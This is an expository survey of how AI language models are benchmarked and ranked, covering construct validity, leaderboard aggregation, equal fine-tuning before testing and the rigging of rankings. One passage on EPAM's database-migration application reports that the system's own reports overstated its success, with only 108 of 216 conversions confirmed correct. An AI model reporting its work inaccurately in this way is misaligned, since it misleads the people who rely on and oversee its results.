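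Ghosh and colleagues tested this by deleting results from four leaderboards. The rankings were about as accurate with 95% of the measurements missing as with none missing. Lacking a better standard, the researchers judged accuracy by how well each ranking agreed with the one from ordinary mean scores. The rankings agreed very closely on one leaderboard of language models and much less closely on one of models that handle images.

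That result applies to whole leaderboards with many thousands of items. It does not necessarily apply to a query that finds 100 items, because a model missing 95% of its results would have answered only about five of them.

They also measured how far the ranking for a topic differs from the overall ranking, and compared this with the difference for items picked at random. The table gives the average correlation with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order:

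| Number of items | Picked at random | Picked for one topic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Topic affects the ranking at every test size, which supports the view that models have specialities. But with 100 items, most of the departure from the overall ranking also appears when the items are chosen at random. Our biochemist could easily mistake that noise for a model's expertise in antibodies.

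A search by topic can also find the wrong kind of question. A query for "perfume" returned one question about which company makes two particular scents and another about how to store perfume. The first requires remembering brands and the second requires common sense, so a ranking based on both is hard to interpret.

### Rating what each item demands

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) addresses this problem by describing the abilities an item requires instead of its topic. Researchers at Cambridge, Princeton, Microsoft and elsewhere wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on each kind of demand, according to *Scales++* (2025). *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, covers 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.

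The researchers then plot how often a model succeeds at each level of each demand. A model might answer nearly all the items that need level 2 reasoning and few of those that need level 4. The 18 curves form the model's ability profile. The ADeLe Team say this can settle arguments about whether AI can reason, since each model can reason up to a certain level, which its profile shows.

A profile can also predict results on new tasks. Someone rates the demands of a new item, and a program compares them with the model's past results. The team tested these predictions on 15 models, using tasks the program had not seen. When they paired an item a model got right with one it got wrong, the program had given the first a better chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to guide a choice, but the program still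 makes many mistakes on single items.

The ADeLe Team object to the Epoch Capabilities Index because it has only one dimension and its scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data. ADeLe's levels come from written rubrics, so a new model cannot shift them. But people chose the rubrics, and another language model applies them. The published profiles cover models such as GPT-4o and o1, which are far behind today's, and the team has asked others to help produce newer versions.

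### Testing a model inside the finished product

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), engineers at the software company EPAM, think even a detailed profile of a model leaves out too much. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, they test models inside small working applications, including a chatbot that answers from company documents and a program that moves databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL. In one experiment, the same configuration change improved the sorting of users' requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points in a second, and had no effect in a third. No one could have predicted these differences from a score for the model alone.

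In the database application, the system's own reports overstated its success. Grynets and colleagues checked 216 converted pieces against a real Oracle database and could confirm only 108 as correct. Their software stores the conditions of every measurement and blocks comparisons between results from different conditions. They decline to produce a universal ranking, and some of their comparisons rest on a single run. They also assume that a team has already made a shortlist from public leaderboards, so their method still needs a general score.

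### Picking a favourite column

The main objection to score profiles is that people will pick the column they like from a table of fifty. Suppose ten equally good models take 50 tests and luck alone decides which comes first in each. Each model will lead five tests on average. The chance that a particular model leads none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so almost every developer will have a first place to advertise. Developers already choose which results to announce, and a wide table gives them more to choose from. Buyers can do the same without noticing, by giving more weight to whatever their preferred model does well.

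In the study by Jung and colleagues, one participant choosing a model for mathematics teaching saw that MiniMax did badly at comparing decimal numbers, and then gave that category less weight because students could probably manage it on their own. It is hard to judge whether this decision reflected sound knowledge of teaching or was an excuse for a model the participant already liked. An interface that updates the ranking after every adjustment makes such excuses easy. Jung and colleagues accept that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or the biases of their organisation.

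The usual reply is that a combined score also gives some results more weight than others, and that somebody else chose which ones. This is true, but Artificial Analysis applies the same published weights to every model, so a developer cannot change them after seeing a bad result.

A better reply is to fix the weights first. The mathematics school can write down its weights of 80% and 20% before it looks at any model, and explain them by what it teaches. Another participant similarly proposed that teams agree on the abilities they need, then on their priorities, and only then look at the ranking. Grynets and colleagues' software similarly freezes each test plan and stores a digital fingerprint of it, so that any later change would be detectable. With ADeLe, a user could also rate the demands of a sample of real work and use them to set the weights.

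Reporting results separately works for people who know what they want the model to do. A journalist who wants to know which company is ahead, or a government comparing two countries, has no list of tasks for deciding how much each result should count. Fifty separate scores are little help to these readers until somebody combines them.

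## The case against using task collections to measure general ability

Some researchers think that no combination of task scores, however careful, can measure general ability. They accept testing a model on many tasks but object to calling the total "language understanding" or "reasoning", because the tasks are a haphazard selection and each one reflects where it came from and why it was made.

### The museum of everything

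The best-known version of this argument is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). Its title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He finds a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and then a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues think people make much the same claim for GLUE, SuperGLUE and ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs.

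Raji and colleagues begin with the choice of tasks. A test of language understanding should start from a theory of what understanding involves and cover its parts. GLUE and SuperGLUE instead consist of tasks that people in the field found interesting, minus some that were dropped for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. Raji and colleagues trace GLUE's tasks to an informal survey of its creators' colleagues, but the proposals they count came from SuperGLUE's public call. They also say that GLUE neglects negation and pragmatics, which is how people convey more than the literal meaning of their words.

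The data also represent some languages and countries far more than others. GLUE covers only English. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. An image search in Hindi for "wedding" or "spice" brings up very different pictures from the same search in English. A high score on ImageNet therefore shows that a model recognises objects mainly as they appear in Western photographs.

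Better task selection could fix both problems, so the case against every possible collection needs a further premise. Raji and colleagues point out that understanding a text takes knowledge of the language and knowledge of the world. Knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained and can be reused across subjects, but knowledge of the world has no limit, so no set of tasks will ever cover it. They therefore say the answer "is not to add more rooms". On this view, a platform with 10,000 tasks is no closer to testing general understanding than GLUE, which had nine.

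Critics accept that a good GLUE score shows a model can handle all of GLUE's tasks, but they worry about what people infer beyond that. Microsoft drew a broad conclusion from SuperGLUE's eight tasks in January 2021, when it announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human score and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

### What a score is evidence of

This concern is called construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes two inferences that people often confuse. If a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, a tester can estimate how it would do on more questions of the same kind, and a longer test makes the estimate more precise. That the model is good at reasoning is a much stronger claim, and adding questions of the same kind does not support it. By the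 chapter's strict definition, a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in that ability cause the differences in scores.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems told as short stories, shows what this involves. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, work through it in detail. Its makers offer it as a way to probe the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. What they sampled was narrower: new word problems that need only basic arithmetic, written by annotators who started from varied prompts. Several other things can also raise or lower the score:

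| What else could affect the score | How a tester could check for it or prevent it |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Rate how much reading and how much reasoning each problem needs |
| Mistakes in arithmetic | Accept an expression such as 3 × 12 and let the scoring program work it out |
| Having seen the questions in training | Keep some questions secret, or write new ones |
| Sensitivity to wording | Ask the same problem in several phrasings |

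Memorisation was a problem for GSM8K. Scores dropped significantly on new questions that other researchers wrote in the same style. Bean and colleagues still conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they have doubts about treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

A model can also score well for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) retell the story of a program that seemed very good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays. It had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Without the images that showed drains, its performance fell by over 20%.

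Testers can look for such faults by comparing benchmarks. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that were too easy or unreliable. One of the remaining 48 was BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. On average, the correlation between BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than that between BBQ accuracy and other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so a company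 could present better reasoning as reduced bias.

Desai and colleagues also compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used different answer formats. Whether two tests shared a format, such as multiple choice, predicted their agreement better than whether they were meant to measure the same ability. This is evidence against assuming that a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. But they sorted the benchmarks under broad labels themselves, and two good tests with the same label may disagree because a label such as "bias" covers several different things. They also did not adjust for strong models' tendency to do well at everything.

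### What the reviews counted

Single cases cannot show how common these faults are, so Bean and colleagues did a systematic review. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts read those papers and accepted 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

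About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the 445 papers had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence or argument that their benchmark measured what it should. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, which means taking test items from whatever data are easy to get. (12.3% relied on it entirely, but the paper does not make clear whether the 27% includes them.) Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not show that a model can handle large numbers.

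These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read the same paper in 46 cases, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, including some of the most widely used.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". The counts don't support a conclusion that strong, because a test may be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues also mostly approve of GSM8K. The counts do show that readers often have to trust that a benchmark is valid without being given evidence.

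In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) graded 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, such as whether the developers define the ability being tested, involve experts in the subject, and list someone to contact. Each criterion earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, and an average of 10 counts as reasonably good. MMLU had the lowest average, 5.5, and GPQA scored 11.0. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers neither tested the same model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty. For 17, they provided no easy way to reproduce the published results.

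Reuel and colleagues say they did not assess construct validity, which would take experts in each subject. Their grades measure how well people designed, documented and maintained a benchmark, so MMLU could improve its grade with tidier code and a contact address. Their method also gives equal weight to criteria that they admit differ greatly in importance, which leaves it open to the same complaint as the suites it grades.

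Eriksson and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity and gaming. They started from Raji and colleagues' paper, followed references and citations, and kept only work that was mainly about problems with benchmarks. The review is therefore a good guide to the criticisms, but it cannot show how many benchmarks have these problems.

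### The comparison with IQ tests

Even if a benchmark's makers define their terms, sample carefully and publish everything, they still have to decide which abilities to test. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that this decision is a value judgment, and that a century of debate over IQ makes the role of values easier to see.

"Intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one we use to describe and praise at the same time. When we call someone open-minded, for example, we describe how they behave and also approve of it. Similarly, people who decide which abilities count as intelligence are partly deciding which abilities deserve admiration.

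Some IQ researchers have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence statistically, as the common factor behind people's results on many mental tests. But somebody has to choose those tests, and researchers have long worried that a different set would produce a different factor. Other researchers defend IQ by showing that it predicts health, education and jobs. They chose those outcomes because people care about them, so this defence also depends on values.

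Makers of AI benchmarks face the same choices. HELM includes a task on detecting toxic language and SuperGLUE does not, and no fact about language settles which is right. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that a test can help make its own predictions come true. If a school gives extra teaching to children with high IQ scores, those children will probably do better later, and the test will look more accurate than it is. In AI, benchmarks that suit neural networks attract money, software and researchers to that approach, and nobody knows how well the alternatives would do with the same investment.

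The comparison shows that no calculation can replace a decision about what matters. But once a school has decided that it cares about mathematics, whether a model gets the sums right is a question of fact, not opinion. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want benchmark makers to consider their values and write them down, and they praise HELM on this point. They do not ask anyone to give up benchmarks.

### Narrower tests with a stated purpose

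Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks should be limited to concrete tasks in a known setting, which was their original use. Early speech recognition competitions tested whether a system could turn speech into text, and people did not treat winning as evidence of general intelligence.

For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as test suites, which are sets of items written to check one thing systematically. To test negation, for example, an author could write pairs of sentences that differ only by the word "not" and see whether the model's answer changes when it should. They also suggest audits for harm to particular groups, and error analysis, in which researchers sort a model's mistakes by cause. Any of these would give a developer a better idea of what to fix than a GLUE average does.

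Bean and colleagues are less radical. In their checklist, they ask authors to define the ability, say what the test leaves out, and score the parts of a broad ability separately. They accept that combining several measures can be useful when no single one is adequate. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a search tool for test items, meant to help users find gaps in what a set of tests covers. Someone interested in code generation can search for items in each programming language and see which languages existing benchmarks cover poorly.

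Narrow tests are more trustworthy because their makers claim less for them. But they are less useful to people who want to use a model for something nobody has tested. These people still have to guess from results on other tasks, and critics of task collections give them little help.

### When a sample can stand for more than itself

Defenders of broad collections can answer that every measurement uses a sample. A poll of 1,000 voters can estimate the views of 50 million to within about three percentage points. Similarly, if the curators of Grover's museum drew objects at random from a complete inventory of the world, they could estimate what share of things are made of metal without owning everything. A collection's finite size is therefore not a fatal objection, even if world knowledge is endless, as long as its makers have defined the domain and sampled it well.

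There is no list of all language tasks to sample from, as pollsters sample from a list of voters. A company can approximate one for its own purposes by sampling last year's customer emails at random. For general ability, the most serious attempt to address the problem so far is ADeLe, which rates test items by the abilities they demand. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, found that these ratings predicted a model's success on single items better than methods that used the items' text directly. The advantage was largest on tasks and whole benchmarks that the prediction program had not seen.

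The same study supports the critics on existing benchmarks, many of which had too few items at some levels of the ability they were meant to test, or also required other, unstated abilities. Zhou and colleagues add that a model's average score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its performance on other tests, even in the same subject.

Several scores together predict a model's other results much better than one score does. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They then predicted the results of 27 newly released models, using five scores from each model and otherwise only data from before its release. Half of the predictions were within 4.83 points of the actual score. That is about as good as anyone could expect, since different testing software alone can move a score by more than five points.

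That experiment used new models but no new benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a collection predicts results on a benchmark outside it. Zhu used 12 benchmarks, four of them modelled on paid or multi-step work, and predicted results on each of those four from the other 11. Results on the four agreed with those on the academic tests almost as closely as with one another, which is hard to explain if every benchmark is informative only about itself. However, the 11 always included the other three work-related benchmarks, and Zhu concedes that holding out all four at once would have been a stricter test.

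A test can also predict results without measuring the ability in its name. Among children, shoe size predicts reading ability, because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models tend to do better at almost everything, and Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. A buyer drawing up a shortlist can use the prediction whatever causes it, but a claim that models have become better at reasoning needs the kind of checks that Bean and colleagues applied to GSM8K. Zhu wants people who call a benchmark valid to say which kind of evidence they mean.

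## The case for ranking models after equal preparation

A ranking that holds up on other tests is enough to tell which of two models is better, even if the scores behind it don't measure an ability. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and his colleagues think benchmarks have worked as contests of this kind. A model's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its score on the next, but the top-ranked model usually stays on top. They argue that general language models made these rankings less reliable because each model has had different preparation for each task. They propose giving every model the same training just before the test.

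*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a field where people design and experiment freely, and benchmarks are the only check on their work. It isn't obvious why this should produce reliable rankings, since researchers reuse the same test sets for years and a model could rank higher by fitting the quirks of their items.

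### Rankings that carried over in the ImageNet period

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether this had happened on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labelled pictures, after almost ten years of competition on both. They built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Then they ran existing models on the old and new sets.

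Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
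| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The more accurate models tended to lose slightly less on the new test. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the original minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to a little more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning. Recht and colleagues think instead that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracies almost exactly matched the originals. Small choices in cleaning the data could therefore move a score by ten points without changing the ranking much.

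The new test sets were still close copies of the old ones. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) introduces a dataset that matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but otherwise differs as much as possible. A program chose the images from the web by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. The classes are unrelated things such as "cleats" and "batter", whereas ImageNet has many breeds of dog. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on ImageNot. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both. Each design's improvement over earlier ones was also about the same on the two datasets. They conclude that there may be nothing very special about ImageNet as a benchmark, apart from its scale and diversity.

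These nine designs were landmarks from across a decade, so they are easier to rank than this year's close rivals. Salaudeen and Hardt also mention earlier work in which rankings carried over less well to some small, old datasets. The agreement is also only in the order of the models, not in the size of the gaps between them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that ImageNet rankings are largely the same whether a model gets one guess or five, but finer comparisons between models depend on the metric.

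In the ImageNot experiment, the rankings agreed among models that had been prepared equally, a detail that matters for language models. The designs did not train well on the new images until Salaudeen and Hardt adjusted the settings, so they gave every design the same few adjustments and the same training budget.

### Training on the test task

Everyone who competed on ImageNet used the same training set, but developers of language models choose their own training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes how some developers mix question-and-answer examples into pretraining, while others try several data mixtures and keep the one that gives the best benchmark results. Both are forms of training on the test task, which means using data that resembles the task without using the test items.

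Training on the test task differs from contamination, in which the training data include the test items themselves. The first is like practising on old examination papers, and the second is like seeing this year's paper before the exam. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider training on the test task wrong, and doubt that anyone could detect or forbid it.

They measured its effect on 56 base models, which are models that have had pretraining but no later tuning to follow instructions. They divided these at November 2023, around the time developers began to report such practices. Newer models often use more computation, so they fitted a formula that allows for this:

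accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point where models start to do better than guessing, α is how fast they improve after that, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the older models that caught up had scored no better than guessing before the fine-tuning.

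Changing the format of the questions gave the clearest evidence about the cause. ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally don't list the options, and the model's answer is the one it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In this format, newer and older models scored within about a point of each other. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so a model that had memorised them should have led in both formats. Equal training on multiple-choice questions reduced both gaps to less than 1.5 points. When the researchers removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead nearly disappeared there too. Much of that lead came from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than greater knowledge.

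The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Few people care whether a model is used to choosing between four letters, but training on 600,000 mathematics examples teaches a model a substantial amount of mathematics. A model that has already had such training may simply be better at the subject, and the experiment treats that advantage as preparation and tries to cancel it out.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared for the thin air. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

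### The same training for 61 models

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the remedy on a larger scale. They took 61 models from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and 24 tasks in language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately for each task, on up to 50,000 of that task's training examples. Each time, they tried three learning rates (how strongly each example changes the model) and kept the version that did best on a separate set of items. They ranked the resulting 1,464 fine-tuned models task by task and compared these rankings with those of the same models as released.

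They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Average agreement (τ) | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Between all 24 tasks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
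| Between NQ-Open, a question-answering task, and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Among language-understanding tasks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Between the two mathematics tasks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Ignoring ties, two tasks with a τ of 0.52 rank 24% of the pairs of models in opposite orders, and two tasks with a τ of 0.76 do so for 12%. Equal training therefore halved the disagreement, and it increased agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of tasks. A suite of tasks that agree this well would also largely avoid the conflict between diversity and stability.

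The mathematics row weakens the case for picking a benchmark close to one's own needs instead of using an overall ranking. A buyer who wanted a model for mathematics would see a noticeably different order on GSM8K than on MathQA. Zhang and colleagues argue that no benchmark matches an application exactly, so every buyer has to generalise somewhat from a test to the job.

Fine-tuning might have created this agreement artificially, by making every model specialize in the same way. Zhang and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, where lower is better. They used 2025 text from Wikipedia, the question site Stack Exchange and scientific preprints, all newer than any of the models. The average τ between perplexity rankings and task rankings rose from a modest 0.48 before equal training to 0.74 afterwards.

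For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning also predicted the task rankings after it (τ = 0.78). This is good evidence that those rankings reflect something the base models already had. The evidence is weaker for models already tuned to follow instructions (τ = 0.51). Instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark results but make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity predicts the rankings less reliably.

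The researchers also applied principal component analysis to the table of scores by model and task. This method finds a few combined scores that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first component accounted for 70% of the variation and the second for 13% in the models as released, compared with 86% and 7% after equal training. Among Qwen models alone, the first component rose from 74% to 93%. Models with more pretraining computation scored higher on this component. Zhang and colleagues infer that potential depends mainly on one underlying factor, and that some of the apparent variety in models' abilities comes from what they happened to be trained on. This is one piece of evidence in a wider dispute about whether a general factor exists.

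These numbers depend partly on which models the researchers chose. The largest had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the smallest had 70 million. Almost any sensible test will rank models of these sizes in the same order, which raises agreement with or without equal training. The improvement from 0.52 to 0.76 is therefore more informative than the 0.76. Zhang and colleagues also left out six tasks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and this may make the method look better than it is. Most of the remaining tasks are multiple-choice.

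### Preparation without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training examples. In March 2026, two researchers at the Technical University of Munich, outside Hardt's group, published a version of equal preparation that needs only one question with its answer. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to copy. The model first practises on the solved question to learn the format. It then attempts each test question 32 times and gets a reward when an answer matches its own most common answer to that question, without ever seeing the correct one.

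Wang and Heckel checked whether practising on test questions helps models only with those questions. They let models practise on half of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves, which suggests that the models had not merely adapted to particular questions.

The correlation between the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The new method was also faster than ordinary fine-tuning. Testing one small model on GSM8K took 19 minutes without preparation, 6.6 times as long with the new method, and about 32 times as long with ordinary fine-tuning.

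Wang and Heckel also found a weakness in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Giving every model the same training is therefore not enough to make a score meaningful, because the score also depends on which training is chosen. But they varied the data for only one model, so they did not show that this choice would change how models rank.

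Another experiment compared two base models with versions that other teams had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the versions built on the larger base model scored about 27 points higher than it on average, but the gap nearly vanished after equal preparation. The exact reduction is uncertain because the 27-point figure comes from earlier papers rather than one controlled test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead. So equal preparation does not erase every difference between models, which helps answer the worry about GSM8K.

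The method can fail when a model's most common answer is wrong. In a test of medical diagnosis, one model that skipped the solved example learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases. Wang and Heckel also say the method is unsuitable for writing code, because agreement between several programs doesn't reliably show that they work.

### How far targeted training can move a ranking

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) also argue, in *Leaderboard Incentives*, that equal preparation would give developers less reason to train for a particular test. They treat a benchmark as a game in which each developer wants a higher place but has to pay for extra training. A developer in place r will try to overtake the model above when doing so costs less than Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ, the difference in reward between the two places. The game has no stable outcome if even one developer is in that position. Otherwise, the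 developers do no extra training and the models rank in order of ability.

After equal training, a lower-ranked model needs more extra training to overtake a higher-ranked one, because each further round of training helps less than the one before. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with five sizes of Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. With no preparation, 18 extra training steps would be enough to change the ranking, but after every model has had 3,000 steps, it would take at least 384,668. The larger number comes from extending the fitted curves to more than a hundred times the range of the data, so it is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

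In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. They used existing tables of scores rather than training any models, and assumed the worst case, in which the developer includes a task's test data in training, the model gets 100% on that task, and its other scores stay the same. This is contamination. Training on the test task without using its test data would usually raise scores by less.

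Under a mean score, the best strategy is to pick the tasks with the most room for improvement. Suppose a model is 8 points behind the leader on average over MMLU's 57 subjects. It needs 8 × 57, or 456 points in total. If it can gain 40 points on each of its weakest subjects, 12 subjects are enough. Under a mean win rate, a large gain on one subject can do no more than take the model to first place on that subject, so the developer usually has to train on more of them. Gordienko and colleagues also tried the median score and pairwise majority, under which the winner must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks needed across all the models:

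| Rule for combining tasks | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A strong contender needs far fewer tasks to take first place than the typical model, which is well behind the leader in these tables. On MMLU, 14% of the models could take first place with at most five subjects under the mean score, compared with 5% under the mean win rate.

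The calculation supports Hardt's view that uneven preparation can decide which model ranks higher. But equal preparation would not solve the problem if one model has memorised the test answers, because fine-tuning the other models on different questions will not give them those answers.

### Potential and the released model

The most obvious difficulty is that most people use a model as released. In Wang and Heckel's medical test, Google's small Gemma-3-1B model diagnosed 21.9% of cases correctly as released and 42.3% after preparation. A clinic that installed it without further training would get the lower accuracy.

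Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use. They offer train-before-test for choosing a model to adapt. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records should care more about how good the model can become than how good it is now. The same applies to a developer deciding which half-trained model to continue training.

A second difficulty is that many companies do not let customers fine-tune their models, or make it hard. Zhang and colleagues reply that in such cases "the problem is with the model provider", and that rankings of this kind would give companies a reason to allow it. That may be right as policy, but it doesn't help anyone compare closed models now. The reinforcement learning version has the same problem because it also requires changing the model. All 61 models in the main study have downloadable weights,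 so nobody knows whether rankings of the leading closed models would agree as well across tasks after equal training.

Zhang and colleagues answer the objection about cost by pointing out that if rankings agree across tasks, a few tasks can replace many. This is a fair reply if the rankings also agree on tasks they didn't test.

It also remains unclear what a ranking made after equal preparation measures. It may measure an ability the models already had but uneven practice had hidden, or how well they learn from a few thousand examples, which is useful but different. Chen and colleagues concede that equal training may blur this distinction. The perplexity results favour the first interpretation for base models, but are less helpful for the instruction-tuned models that most people use.

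An experiment could separate these readings, and Zhang and colleagues already have the scores for a first attempt. They could set one task aside, rank the models on the other 23, once as released and once after equal training, and check which ranking better predicts the order of the released models on the remaining task. If the ranking after equal training does, it reflects an ability that benefits even people who never fine-tune a model. If it predicts the order only after the models have also trained on the remaining task, it measures how well they learn and is mainly useful to people who plan to adapt a model. A stronger version would compare models of similar size, so that neither ranking could succeed just by separating large models from small ones. It would also test the models on work they had not practised, such as a company's own customer enquiries, instead of another multiple-choice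 test.

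## Whether benchmarks measure one ability or several

A combined score loses very little information if every benchmark measures the same ability, but if benchmarks measure unrelated abilities, it mostly reflects how many tests of each kind it includes. Zhang and colleagues found that a single component accounted for most of the variation between models after equal training, but people usually choose among models as released. Almost all studies of released models find one large dimension that the tests share, though they disagree about how much variation it leaves unexplained and why it exists.

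### One table, two descriptions

The statistics are easier to follow on a small table. Suppose five models take four tests:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Translation | Summarising | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 29 | 21 | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| Model B | 48 | 52 | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| Model C | 46 | 54 | 46 | 54 | 50 |
| Model D | 48 | 52 | 68 | 72 | 60 |
| Model E | 79 | 71 | 69 | 61 | 70 |

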